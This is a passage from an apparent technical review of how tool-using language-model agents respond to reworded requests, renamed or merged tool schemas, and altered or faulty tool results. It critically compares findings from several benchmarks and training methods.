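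Every question went through five kinds of edit. Two change the words that carry the meaning, by paraphrasing the question or swapping in synonyms. The other three change the presentation, by reordering sentences, changing the layout or inserting an irrelevant sentence. For each combination, Zhang and Guo calculated

gap = mean inconsistency rate for paraphrases and synonyms − mean inconsistency rate for order, layout and distractors

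Random variation between runs raises both rates, so subtracting one from the other removes much of its effect. The average gap was 19.69 percentage points, and it was positive in 64 of the 68 combinations.

Zhang and Guo tested whether the gap between paraphrases and layout changes arises only because paraphrases change more text. Within each combination, they sorted the altered questions into ten bins by edit distance and kept equal numbers of rewordings and presentation changes in each bin, so that both groups had similar distances. If a bin contained 12 rewordings and 5 presentation changes, for example, they kept 5 of each. After matching, the mean gap rose slightly, from 18.90 to 19.69 points, while the median fell from 18.75 to 15.50. Matching instead by shared words, by change in length, or by similarity of meaning as encoded by a separate language model gave mean gaps between 18.9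 and 20.9 points.

This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but edit distance is a poor predictor of how much a change disturbs an agent. Paraphrases are also more likely to change the meaning by accident, and the doubts about the judge from the section on making altered tasks apply here too.

The size of the gap is much less certain than it appears from the headline figure, because it depends heavily on two small Qwen models. Without them, the gap falls to 11.10 points over 48 combinations, so it must average about 40 points over the 20 that involve them. The smaller one, Qwen2.5-3B, also wrote most of the rewordings, which may or may not be why the gap is larger for these models.

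Another part of the paper is hard to reconcile with the main result. It lists 28 combinations from the original set, and the gap is positive in only 14 of them, with an average of about 5 points. If these 28 are among the 68, at least 14 of the 68 should lack a positive gap, but the main result has only four. Zhang and Guo may have measured the two sets differently, but they don't explain the discrepancy.

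### The model they held back

Zhang and Guo used the 28 combinations to make a more specific prediction, that the gap would appear when a capable model works on problems within its reach and disappear with weak models or very hard mathematics. They fixed the groups and the analysis before looking at any results from an eleventh model, Qwen2.5-14B. Fixing these in advance is good practice and still uncommon in this field.

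The gap averaged 1.08 points in the group where one was expected and 0.38 points in the other. It was positive in three of the four combinations in the first group, but if the true gap were zero, at least three of four would be positive about 31 percent of the time.

Zhang and Guo nevertheless describe the prediction as confirmed. Their evidence is a pooled comparison, in which the gap is 10.0 points in one group and −1.4 in the other. However, 28 of the 34 combinations in the pool are the ones that led to the prediction, so the pooled result mostly repeats the earlier finding. The new model's results alone are compatible with a small gap or none at all.

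Zhang and Guo analyzed 1,800 runs of the same model to find where its reasoning starts to differ. After a paraphrase or synonym swap, the agent's first action usually stayed the same, but from the second step its written thoughts were less similar to those in the original run than they were after a presentation change. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the gap between the two kinds of change was 0.056 at step two, 0.093 at step three and 0.088 at step four. Zhang and Guo call this pattern "stealth divergence", because someone who checks only the first action would see nothing unusual.

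They also counted how many steps in a row did not match the original run after the first difference. Rewording added 0.17 steps on average, or about one extra step in every six runs. Only 2.4 and 2.0 percent of runs returned to the original path after the two kinds of edit.

This model's final answers changed only about a point more often after rewording, so most of the extra early drift had no effect on the answer. Some of that drift may just be vocabulary. An agent that reads "purchase" instead of "buy" will probably write "purchase" in its reasoning, and a comparison of the texts will count that as a difference even if the calculation is the same. In the original ten models, the extra steps were clear only on GSM8K. The estimated increase was close to zero on MATH, and on HotpotQA the estimate was for fewer steps.

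The tasks also matter, because two of the three benchmarks are mathematics, where a slip in reading the problem can change the final number. None of the three was designed to test whether an agent picks the right tool from a list or enters the right value in a field. The effects of rewording and layout changes may well differ in ordinary tool use, since the routes described above mostly depend on the words of the request, but these results don't show by how much. It makes sense for evaluators to report rewording and layout separately, and to compare the final answers and all tool calls instead of only the first call.

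### Why two benchmarks seem to disagree

Two results on rewording are much closer than they look, because both figures are averages over changes of very different strength. Zhou and colleagues conclude that each of their 21 models loses less than 5 points when the text of requests and tool documentation changes. In *ToolRobustBench*, average success falls by more than 20 points, from almost 99 percent on clean tasks to 77.3 percent on the matching altered requests.

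The sub-5-point figure combines four changes, only two of which alter the request. The table separates them, using averages calculated from Zhou and colleagues' results for each model. A negative loss is a gain.

| Change | Average loss (points) | Range over 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| Typos in the request | 7.7 | 3.0 to 13.1 |
| Paraphrased request | 2.1 | −1.0 to 8.5 |
| Paraphrased tool descriptions | 0.3 | −1.5 to 4.5 |
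| Paraphrased argument descriptions | 0.7 | −1.5 to 5.0 |

Typos lowered every model's score, and for five models the loss was larger than its margin of error of about 9 points. OpenAI's o4-mini lost 9.0 points with typos and 8.5 with paraphrased requests. Its average loss over the four changes was only 4.9 points because rewording the tool descriptions made almost no difference.

Typos probably do more harm than paraphrases because they can damage the values the agent has to copy. The paraphrasing model had instructions to leave names, numbers and dates alone, but some of the typos fell inside names, as in the hospital booking for "Jonh". An agent that copies such a name faithfully may get no credit, so part of the 7.7 points could be a fault of the test. To measure that part, an evaluator could mark the tasks in which a typo falls inside a value and score them separately.

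The 77.3 percent success rate in *ToolRobustBench* is an average over three levels of severity. Across its seven models, success averaged 95.8 percent with light changes to the request, 86.6 percent with medium changes and 49.4 percent with heavy ones. Success on unchanged requests was 98.8 percent, so light changes lowered success by 3 points, about the same as the average drop across Zhou and colleagues' four changes. Nearly all of the apparent conflict between the two results comes from the medium and heavy levels.

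Those levels cover much more than rewording, since three of the four kinds of request change make details vague, add distractions or introduce a contradiction, such as a late revision of what the user wants. The designers specify one intended target for each contradictory request, but an agent that follows the other instruction, or would prefer to ask, isn't necessarily wrong. The published results aren't broken down by kind and severity together, so they don't show how much heavily indirect wording alone lowers performance. The average of 77.3 percent fairly summarizes how these models handle difficult requests, but it is a poor estimate of the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

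The small losses in Zhou and colleagues' results are also uncertain. With 199 tasks, the margins on the four-change averages are about ±7 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, lost 1.9 points with a margin of ±7.5, which is compatible with a gain of more than 5 points or a loss of more than 9. This result doesn't establish that the changes leave the model's performance unaffected. Comparing the original and changed versions of each task as a pair would narrow the margin, but 199 tasks would still be too few to detect a loss of a point or two. If 20 percent of results change, as in the previous section's example, an evaluator needs about 1,900 pairs of tasks for a margin of ±2 points.

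## Why renamed tools and changed schemas cause errors, and which repairs help

An agent picks a tool by comparing the request with the schema, so a change to the schema can mislead it just as a reworded request can. Suppliers rename tools, add arguments and merge functions, usually for reasons unrelated to language models.

Suppose the supplier of the Paris weather tool renames `get_weather` to `svc_0417` but keeps its description, "Returns the forecast for a city and date". The agent's tool list also contains `get_climate`, which returns long-term averages. The correct call is now `svc_0417(city="Paris", date="2026-10-08", unit="celsius")`.

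An agent that chooses tools by familiar words may call `get_climate(city="Paris", date="2026-10-08", unit="celsius")` instead of `svc_0417`, because "climate" suggests temperature and the agent gives the name more weight than the description. The call runs without an error but returns the wrong number.

An agent that learned its job on the old interface may instead call `get_weather(city="Paris", date="2026-10-08", unit="celsius")`, which fails at once because no tool of that name is on the list any more. In the log, a call to a wrong tool from the current list suggests that the agent was attracted to the tool's name, while a call to a tool that isn't on the list suggests a learned habit. The second sign isn't conclusive, because an agent can also copy an old name from earlier in the conversation.

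### Misleading names and added tools

Zhou and colleagues tested misleading metadata and added tools on 21 models. Altered metadata lowered scores by 41 points on average, with losses from 32 to 51 points. Added tools lowered scores by 15 points on average, and 19 of the 21 models lost between 10 and 20. These averages combine very different kinds of changes, not all of them harmless. The table gives the average loss for each kind, calculated from the results for individual models.

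| Change | Average loss (points) | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar tools with other purposes | 8.5 | Yes, if none of them can do the task |
| A second tool with the same name (five types) | 15 to 19 | Mostly, but not where only the argument names differ |
| A rival tool, and a request for a cheap option | 35 | Only if the descriptions show which tool is cheaper |
| A rival tool, and a request for a fast option | 37 | Only if the descriptions show which tool is faster |
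| A rival tool with a neutral suffix, and a request for a cheap option | 25 | As above |
| The correct tool's name abbreviated (two types) | More than 50 | Doubtful, because the original tool is still on the list |

The top row is the best measure of what a longer tool list does by itself. The model that invented the extra tools was told to give them different purposes, and in one task it added `mutation_type.annotate` and `mutation_type.predict_effect` alongside the correct `mutation_type.find`. The loss of 8.5 points is serious, but about half the loss from duplicate names.

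Zhou and colleagues give two accounts of the cost and speed changes, and whether the changes are harmless depends on which account is accurate. In their list of changes, the misleading description is on the correct tool. That change is not harmless, because the description steers the agent away from the tool it should choose. In their error analysis, the higher cost is in the description of an attractively named rival. That change is harmless, because an agent that reads the descriptions can still find the right tool, and a failure shows that the agent relied on the name instead.

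Names seem to matter. According to the list of changes, the rival tool normally has a suffix such as `_Budget` or `_Fast`, and replacing it with a neutral `_1` reduced the average loss on cost tasks from 35 to 25 points, as we'd expect if attractive words drive the choice. But the comparison isn't clean, because in the published examples both versions have the neutral suffix and the requests are also worded differently.

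Tasks with abbreviated names make up about two-fifths of the altered-metadata tasks, and without them the average loss would be roughly 30 points instead of 41. The difference is even larger for OpenAI's o4-mini, which lost at least 49 points on the abbreviated names but 10, 14 and 16 points on the three kinds of cost and speed change in the table. The 10-point loss is within its margin of error. Most of o4-mini's reported loss of 32.6 points therefore comes from the abbreviated-name tasks, which an evaluator should probably leave out of the headline figure.

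Larger models did not reliably lose less performance. The table compares three model families, all based on the open Qwen3 models. MUA-RL and LoopTool are versions further trained in tool use. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | Loss with added tools: 8B, 14B, 32B | Loss with altered metadata: 8B, 14B, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 17.1, 14.3, 10.4 | 40.9, 46.4, 36.6 |
| MUA-RL | 15.6, 9.0, −1.0 | 40.1, 33.4, 39.7 |
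| LoopTool | 17.3, not tested, 12.0 | 42.9, not tested, 50.9 |

With added tools, the loss shrinks as models get larger in every family. Each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so no single step up in size is convincing, but the agreement across families is suggestive. The small gain for the largest MUA-RL model may come from comparing scores on different sets of tasks. With altered metadata, there is no trend with size. LoopTool's 32B model had the best clean score of all 21 models and also the largest loss. The largest open model in the comparison has 32 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to the far larger commercial models.

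### One action, 32 schemas

The schema's effect is easier to isolate when every task and underlying function stays fixed and only the way the agent has to write the call changes. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, built a simulated environment for this purpose, with 168 functions in 12 areas such as home heating, car controls and calendars, and 2,748 requests that each need one to six calls. A program translates each altered call back into a call to the original function, so every schema is scored the same way. Before testing any model, they ran about 50,000 reference solutions through this translation and found three mistakes in their conversion code.

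The researchers tested nine open models on 32 equivalent schemas, and two commercial models, gpt-6-luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13 of those schemas. For eight of the schemas, the table shows how to set an upstairs thermostat to 21 degrees and how often Qwen3-4B, a small open model, completed the tasks with each schema.

| Schema | The call the agent must write | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", mode="heat", temperature=21)` | 77 |
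| Meaningless name | `fn_1748c5(...)` with the same arguments | 75 |
| Nested arguments | `set_thermostat(options={...})` with the same three values inside | 77 |
| Split tools | `set_thermostat_mode_heat(zone="upstairs", temperature=21)` | 76 |
| One merged tool | `execute(operation="set_thermostat", ...)` with each argument's name prefixed, as in `set_thermostat::zone` | 36 |
| Look-up first | `resolve_set_thermostat__zone(query="upstairs")`, then the main call with the returned reference | 77 |
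| Transaction | One call to open, one for each argument, one to commit | 28 |
| Schema discovery | `list_methods(class="climate")`, then `invoke(...)` with the method and arguments it lists | 7 |

In the second row, replacing every tool name with a meaningless string, while keeping the descriptions, changed the scores of eight of the nine open models by 3 points or less. This is evidence against the idea that agents mainly choose tools by familiar words. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, which fell from 54 to 27 percent. The larger Qwen2.5 models lost much less: 3 points at 14B and nothing at 32B. Deleting the descriptions and keeping the names also did little harm. Either names or descriptions alone seem to be enough for most models.

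This can be reconciled with Zhou and colleagues' results. When a tool's name is meaningless, the agent relies on the description, but a rival tool called `AddAgenda_Budget` can mislead it. Familiar words seem to cause errors mainly when they are attached to the wrong tool, and an evaluator who tests only opaque names will miss this. Descriptions also matter more when names explain less. On tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, deleting descriptions lowered the score of the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B by 23 points.

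Merging tools did much more harm than splitting them. Putting all the functions of an area into one tool lowered success by a median of 19 points, but the losses varied widely. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.5-27B each lost 1 point, while Gemma-4-12B fell from 79 percent to zero. No layout for the merged tool's arguments was safe for all the models. Qwen3.5-27B handled a separate prefixed field for each argument but lost 64 points when the same values went into a single shared `arguments` object. Gemma-4-12B did best with a third layout, which gives each function its own object, and lost only 3 points.

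How functions were grouped into tools affected scores more than what the tools were called. When Liu and colleagues sorted all 168 functions into 12 merged tools, seven of the eight models tested scored 6 to 46 points higher with sensible groups than with random ones. Replacing the names of the sensible groups with labels such as `group_01` lowered scores by at most 10 points.

The two commercial models also varied, each by 32 points between its best and worst schemas. Both were weakest on the schemas that listed all 168 functions at once. One of these schemas also adds a prefix to every tool name, but a control experiment on Qwen3-4B suggests that the longer list caused the errors, not the renaming. Qwen3-4B scored 71 percent on the full list with the original names and 70 percent with the prefixed ones.

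All 32 schemas are harmless by the definition used here, because the agent can still reach the same end state and can find out how. But some of them make the task longer, which alone should lower the score. The average tool has 2.4 arguments, so the transaction schema turns one call into about 4.4. If Qwen3-4B were equally reliable on every call and its errors were independent, its success rate would fall from 77 percent to 32 percent (0.77^4.4). The measured rate was 28 percent, so most of the drop may come from the extra calls. Extra calls don't always lower the score, since Qwen2.5-32B scored 77 percent under the transaction schema and 76 percent under the original. Still, an evaluator who wants to measure sensitivity to form should compare schemas that need the same number of calls.

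Liu and colleagues also rewrote the tools of four existing benchmarks, where merging tools caused severe losses even for a strong model. Qwen3.5-27B, which had lost 1 point in the simulated environment, lost 67 points on BFCL, 44 on AutomationBench (office automation tasks) and 26 on MCP-Atlas (tasks across many tool servers). These figures are hard to compare because the two experiments handled invalid calls differently. In the simulated environment, the agent received an error message and could try again, while the benchmark software silently dropped the call. Real services usually return an error, so the benchmark figures probably overstate the loss in practice, though the results don't show by how much.

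### Interfaces learned in training

In some models, most of the loss from merging occurs because the model calls the original functions directly instead of using the merged tool. Liu and colleagues reran the tasks with a more forgiving program that accepted any call it could translate into an original function. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which had scored 7 percent under the merged schema, gained 69 points, bringing it to within a point of its original 77 percent. It had chosen the right functions and values, but it wrote `set_thermostat(zone="upstairs", ...)` when the only tool on the list was `execute`. Qwen3-4B gained 38 points and was also almost back to its original score.

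These models had not trained on this thermostat. The merged tool listed `set_thermostat` as a permitted operation, but the models treated it as a separate tool, presumably because nearly all their training examples had one tool per function. So an agent can learn the general form of an interface as well as its specific names.

Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) explain in *One Task, Many Interfaces* why training would have this effect. While the interface stays the same, an agent that reads the tool descriptions makes the same calls and earns the same rewards as one that remembers which name worked last time, so training doesn't favour reading. The two agents behave differently only when the interface changes. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a cue that happens to work on its training data.

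Lv and colleagues tested for the shortcut directly. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 samples of simple map searches and calculations until both were close to perfect on the original interface. One version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example runs. The other used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own calls and receives a reward when they work. They then tested both on 880 samples with kinds of change that neither had seen. They added meaningless suffixes to tool names, or replaced the names with synonyms or random identifiers such as `Tool_2A3D`. They also renamed the key that introduces a call's arguments from `arguments` to `args` or `parameters`, to check whether the agent had memorised the format of a call as well as its content.

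The fine-tuned agent depended rigidly on the names it had memorised, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning based its choices more on the tool descriptions. Both got worse when the environment changed. Lv and colleagues also score how long an agent persists with a tool that no longer works, using exp(−(n − 1)), where n is the number of invalid attempts. One attempt scores 1, two score 0.37 and three score 0.14. This score is a useful addition to a success rate because an agent that tries the old name once and then reads the tool list wastes far fewer turns than one that repeats the old name until it runs out.

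Some of their other tests use changes that don't meet the definition of harmless, but they check for the same habit. In one, a tool multiplied a value by 0.5 during training, and its new description gives a factor of 0.1. An agent that still reports the old result is relying on what it learned in training instead of reading the new description.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, changed the interface in two steps of increasing strength. They used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out household chores, and wrote three versions of its tools:

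- Version 1.0 has 13 tools with short names, and the agent moves with `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")`.
- Version 1.1 renames every tool and argument, so the same move is `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")`.
- Version 2.0 also merges the 13 tools into five, and the move becomes `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")`.

The instructions always describe the current version, and a call in an old form returns only the message "Invalid tool format". The training set has 3,553 chores and the test set has 274. Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of help in the harness, the program that surrounds the model and controls its input. The barest harness gives a one-line description of each tool. The middle one also lists the tools usable at each step. The richest adds each tool's preconditions and what the agent is carrying.

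Agents trained with the most minimal harness did about as well on version 1.0 as agents trained with the informative ones, but their success dropped drastically on version 2.0, where the other agents adapted far better. Adding the extra information only after training helped less than providing it throughout. This fits the shortcut explanation quite well, because an agent that sees a current list of tools at every training step can learn to read the list, while an agent without one has to remember the tools. But the list also reveals which actions are possible, which the game's simulator computes. Some of the advantage may come from that information rather than from the interface, and a developer whose tools have no such simulator couldn't build the list.

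Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that training can make an agent dependent on one interface. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on correct runs that used only the original schema. Its score rose by 2 points on that schema but fell by 26 on a schema with one merged tool for each area, by 13 on the look-up schema and by 10 on the transaction schema. Reinforcement learning on the same requests, again with only the original schema, lowered none of these scores. Lv and colleagues found the same contrast, so imitating example runs seems to be the riskier method. This makes sense because fine-tuning rewards the exact text of a call, while reinforcement learning rewards any call that works.

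A model can also pick up old tool names from its conversation history, without any training on them. When Liu and colleagues prepared the four existing benchmarks, they found that a model with old tool names in its history copied them on the next turn. An evaluator who renames a tool partway through a run, or starts from a saved conversation, should decide whether to keep the old name in the history, and record that choice. A developer who renames a tool in a live product will face the same problem in every conversation already under way.

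### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

If agents fail because familiar words are missing, restoring those words should help. In a test in *ToolRobustBench*, adding plain aliases for the tools raised gpt-5.4-mini's successes from 21 to 30 out of 30 cases. If aliases made no difference, all nine changes would go in the same direction only about four times in a thousand, so the improvement is very probably real despite the small sample.

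The improvement from adding an alias is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. *ToolRobustBench* changes descriptions as well as names, and it blurs the boundaries between similar tools, so an alias may help by supplying information the altered schema lacked rather than by giving the agent a familiar word. An evaluator could test this by adding the same alias to a schema with a complete description. If the agent still improves, the familiar wording itself matters. The distinction is less important to a developer, because an alias adds only a few words and is worth trying either way.

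If the errors come from habit in how the agent writes its calls, forcing it to use a listed tool should help, and it does. Constrained decoding restricts the model's output to text that fits a given pattern. Liu and colleagues applied it to the first call of each task, so the model could name only listed tools. Under the merged schema, Qwen3-30B-A3B rose from 7 to 74 percent and Gemma-4-12B from zero to 50. The table shows how this and other repairs changed Qwen3-4B's results, in percentage points. "Original" training used only the original schema, and "mixed" training rotated through seven schemas, including the original.

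| Schema | Untrained success (%) | One-sentence instruction | Constrained first call | Fine-tuning: original / mixed | Reinforcement learning: original / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | not needed | 0 | +2 / −8 | +5 / +4 |
| One merged tool | 36 | +28 | +29 | +11 / +34 | +11 / +43 |
| One merged tool per area | 66 | +1 | −2 | −26 / 0 | +5 / +5 |
| Transaction | 28 | +6 | −11 | −10 / +23 | +2 / +34 |
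| Schema discovery | 7 | +45 | +2 | −5 / +67 | +6 / +68 |

The one-sentence instruction tells the agent how to write calls under the current schema. For schema discovery, the instruction is to retrieve the method and argument names first instead of guessing them. Adding it alone raised success from 7 to 52 percent, which suggests that guessing was a large part of the problem. The instruction for the transaction schema barely changed success. That would make sense if most of the loss there comes from the number of steps, which the instruction doesn't reduce.

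Neither repair is safe to apply everywhere. Constrained decoding lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 12 points on the merged schema and Qwen3-4B's by 11 on transactions. Both repairs also depend on someone knowing that the interface has changed, so they will not help when a supplier updates it without notice.

### Training on altered tasks

Training could in principle teach an agent a general habit of reading the schema, which would help with changes nobody foresaw. To test this, an evaluator has to leave some kinds of change out of training and measure how much the agent improves on them.

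Zhou and colleagues based their method, ToolRL-DR, on a robotics technique called domain randomisation (DR). Engineers train a robot in simulation with randomly varied friction, mass and textures, so that the real world looks like one more variation. ToolRL is an existing recipe that uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 4,000 clean tasks. For each task, the model produces several responses, a program scores the tool name and arguments in each, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more probable. Zhou and colleagues kept the recipe but replaced every clean task with an altered one, drawn evenly from the 16 types that change wording, add tools or alter metadata. They left out runtime errors, which arise only when a tool runs.

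| Type of change | Loss before tool training | Loss after ToolRL on clean tasks | Loss after ToolRL-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered metadata | 44.6 | 45.0 | 33.1 |
| Added tools | 19.5 | 14.3 | 14.7 |
| Runtime errors (not in training) | 23.7 | 31.5 | 23.1 |

When metadata is altered, success drops by 11.9 points less than it does after clean training, and success on unaltered tasks stayed at about 64 percent. Much of the improvement comes from tasks that ask for a cheap option, where the drop shrank from 44 to 18 points. This is roughly what we'd expect if the agent had learned to distrust attractive names.

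ToolRL-DR brought no improvement when tools were added, even though over a third of its training tasks had added tools. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3B model's ability to tell duplicate tools apart depends on its capacity, not its training data. Larger models lose less when tools are added, which is consistent with this explanation. Alternatively, some of the duplicates may be impossible to tell apart, and no amount of training would help with those.

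Zhou and colleagues are most surprised that ToolRL-DR reduced the loss with runtime errors, by 8.4 points or about 27 percent, because the training contained no such errors. They attribute the improvement to persistence. The agent gave up without a second call in 380 failed cases after clean training, and in about 240 after ToolRL-DR. But before any tool training, the same model lost 23.7 points with runtime errors (first column of the table), almost exactly what it lost after ToolRL-DR. Clean training seems to have made the agent more fragile. Although the ToolRL-DR agent succeeds more often under runtime errors than the untrained model (41 percent compared with 37), varied training seems to have avoided that damage more than it taught a new skill. Each column describes one training run, so chance differences between runs could explain part of the gap.

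A separate experiment tested whether training on some kinds of change helps agents handle others. An agent trained on clean tasks solved 18.8 percent of the tasks with altered metadata. Training on changed wording and added tools, but not altered metadata, raised this to 23.0 percent. Including altered metadata in a training set of the same size raised it to 30.3 percent. Training on other changes therefore accounted for a little over a third of the gain, and the rest required training on altered metadata.

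Liu and colleagues' mixed training had similar results. Reinforcement learning on seven schemas repaired performance on the worst ones without lowering any other score. Fine-tuning on the same mixture also repaired performance on those schemas, but lowered the score on the original schema by 8 points. Fine-tuning was also erratic, with success on the original schema ranging from 42 to 84 percent across four runs that differed only in their random seed.

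To see what carries over, they fine-tuned the model on seven kinds of change and tested it on others. The average gains were:

- 14.6 points on the changes in the training set;
- 11.2 points on a stronger version of one of them;
- 8.8 points on new combinations of them;
- 1.2 points on new ways of organising whole classes of functions;
- −2.4 points on new ways of splitting and merging tools.

They conclude that training fixes the errors a schema causes only when that schema appears in the training data. Their own smaller experiments suggest that this is too strong. Fine-tuning on the transaction schema alone raised success with one merged tool from 37 to 75 percent, even though that training included no merged tools. An earlier training mixture that did include merged tools reached 69 percent. Both figures are averages over only two or three runs, but the gain is too large to dismiss.

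With both the transaction and merged schemas, the agent fails if it writes the call it is used to. Practice with one may teach it to check the list before writing, which would help with the other. A further result supports this guess. With reinforcement learning on transactions alone, success on schema discovery rose from 7 to 49 percent when the environment rejected invalid calls, but stayed at 8 percent when it silently executed them. Explaining the rejection made no difference. These were single runs, and success rose only to 20 percent in another setting of the same training, so the idea needs a proper test. If it holds up, developers should train agents in environments that reject invalid calls instead of interpreting and executing them.

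The gains nearly disappeared on the four existing benchmarks. After mixed reinforcement learning, Qwen3-4B improved by an average of 3 points under the schemas it had trained on and 0.3 points under the others. Some individual gains were larger, such as 21 points with merged tools on a retail benchmark. But the repair added 43 points in the simulated environment and only a few elsewhere, so it mostly taught the agent about that environment.

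### Training for the same choice under two interfaces

Tajdini and colleagues think varied training carries over so poorly because it scores each altered task separately. An agent can therefore learn a different shortcut for every interface in the training set and never learn that two interfaces are equivalent. Their remedy, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR), penalizes the agent whenever it chooses differently under two versions of the same task.

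The first step replaces the names of tools and their arguments with neutral ones, so `forecast(city, date)` becomes `function_01(arg_01, arg_02)`, with its description unchanged. When the agent is in use, a small program makes the same replacement and translates the agent's calls back, so the model never sees the supplier's names. The second step creates an altered copy of each training task. The copy gives every tool new neutral names and a new place in the list, and adds a degraded version next to it, for instance one described as deprecated or slower.

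Because the program made the copy, it knows which tools correspond. It can therefore compare the agent's probabilities for the same choice under both versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / q(a))

Here a is one of the available tools or the option of making no call, q(a) is its probability under the neutral version, and p(a) is its probability under the altered copy. Suppose that for the Paris request the agent gives the forecast tool a probability of 0.90, the climate tool 0.05 and no call 0.05 under the neutral version, but 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 under the altered copy. The divergence is then about 0.36, whereas it would be zero if the two sets of probabilities matched. Training adjusts the model to reduce it. The comparison covers only the choice of tool, so the model still has to learn the arguments from the ordinary reward.

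CIPR makes this comparison in two ways. When only the names differ, it takes one finished response, substitutes the new names and compares the probabilities at each decision. When the copy also has new tools, the agent may reasonably think differently, so CIPR has the agent write separate responses to each version and compares the averages.

Tajdini and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B, on 3,920 tasks from the ToolRL collection and tested them on kinds of interface change absent from training. These changes reduced an ordinarily trained agent's accuracy by nearly 25 percent. CIPR recovered 10.5 percent while preserving accuracy on the unchanged interface. If the two figures are on the same scale, CIPR recovered about two-fifths of the loss.

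Part of this comes from the translation program, not the penalty. Renaming a tool can't confuse an agent that never sees tool names, however it was trained. The fairer comparison is with an agent trained on the same altered copies without the penalty. CIPR did better than that agent on all three groups of unfamiliar changes. This is the best evidence so far that training can carry over to new kinds of change, although it comes from small models and the team that designed the method.

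Hiding the names also makes the agent more dependent on the descriptions. The experiments with meaningless names showed that names and descriptions can substitute for each other, but a name like `function_01` can't make up for a poor description. If the supplier's description is vague or missing, hiding the original name removes the agent's only clue to what the tool does. A developer should read the descriptions before adopting this approach and fill in the poor ones.

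A developer who controls the schema may find it easier to choose one that the model already handles. To compare candidate schemas, Liu and colleagues ran about 100 of the real tasks on each. This ranked the schemas almost as a full evaluation did, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and 36 tasks gave 0.72. Simple test instructions written from the schema alone did worse, at 0.57, because models often follow an unfamiliar format on an isolated call but abandon it in the middle of a longer job. These simple tests stopped being useful as a warning after training on mixed schemas, because the trained model passed 97 to 99 percent of them while its benchmark results hardly changed.

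## Why changed or faulty tool results lead agents astray

An agent can pick the right tool and call it correctly but still go wrong when it reads the result. One misread field or false value can cause problems far beyond that call.

### How one misread field spreads

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, describe the process as a loop:

aₜ = A(q, hₜ, T)

oₜ = E(aₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

Here q is the user's request, T is the set of tools, and hₜ is the history at step t. The agent A chooses an action aₜ, the environment E returns an observation oₜ, and the surrounding program adds both to the history (⊕). No step in the loop checks that the observation is correct.

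Suppose a user wants a restaurant table in Paris tomorrow, outdoors if the temperature will reach 15 °C. The weather tool used to return `{"current_temperature": 12, "forecast_temperature": 17}`, but its supplier has changed this to `{"current": {"temp": 12}, "forecast": {"temp": 17}}`. Both values are still there and clearly labelled, but an agent that takes the first `temp` it finds reads 12. It writes that tomorrow will be too cold, calls `book_table(seating="indoor")`, receives the restaurant's confirmation, and tells the user that it booked a table inside because of the weather.

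The agent's later steps make sense given the misreading. Both calls run without an error, and the confirmation looks like success. The correct value stays in the history, but the agent has no particular reason to go back to it. The rest of the run would look the same if the tool had returned 12 as the forecast, so an evaluator has to read the returned record to tell a misreading from a false value.

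A false tool result can also lead an agent to abandon a correct answer. *ToolGate* (2026) examined 309 cases in which an agent had correctly answered a question about an image before a tool returned a wrong result. In 43 of them (14 percent), the agent's answer became wrong. A model judged which tool outputs were wrong, so the figure is rough.

### What can come back from a tool

The table sorts altered results by what an agent should do about them, using the Paris forecast of 17 °C.

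| What comes back | Example | Sensible response | Harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same values in a new form | Renamed keys, reordered or nested fields | Read the forecast as before | Yes, if the labels are still clear |
| Stale content | Yesterday's forecast | Call again | Only if a date or another source reveals the problem |
| Missing content | A record without the forecast | Call again, try another tool, or report the gap | Only if the value is available elsewhere |
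| False content | 27 instead of 17 | Check another source | Only if there is a reason to check and a source to check against |
| An explicit error | "Service unavailable" | Retry, switch tools or report the failure | Only if a retry or another tool works |

Researchers call stale, missing or false content a silent error when no error message accompanies it. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study that gave models a broken calculator, argued that most failures of the tools themselves are silent. *When Tools Fail* (2026) also distinguishes transient faults, which a retry resolves, from permanent ones, which force the agent to find another way to do the task or stop.

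Zhang and colleagues left stale values out of their benchmark because the agent would have no evidence that a value was old.

### Seven models on altered results

*ToolRobustBench* has the most detailed comparison of altered tool results with other kinds of change. The seven models it tested solved 97.9 percent of the clean tasks. The table gives their average success rates in percent, calculated from the results for each model.

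| What changes | Clean | Light | Medium | Heavy | Average of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 99.4 | 99.5 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 91.8 |
| User's request | 98.8 | 95.8 | 86.6 | 49.4 | 77.3 |
| Runtime | 97.9 | 95.4 | 60.3 | 50.6 | 68.8 |
| Returned data | 95.5 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 21.6 | 45.5 |

Light changes to the returned data did more harm than heavy changes to the interface. Every model did worst when the returned data was changed, and none reached 60 percent. These scores were low partly because heavy changes to the data often removed evidence that even a person couldn't recover.

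But unsolvable tasks can't explain the 46.0 percent success rate when only the structure changed. Success was 14.2 percent on tasks with missing evidence, so it must have averaged about 61 percent on the remaining two kinds, false values and competing answers, to give the overall 45.5 percent. Oddly, the models seem to have coped better with false information than with correct information in a new layout.

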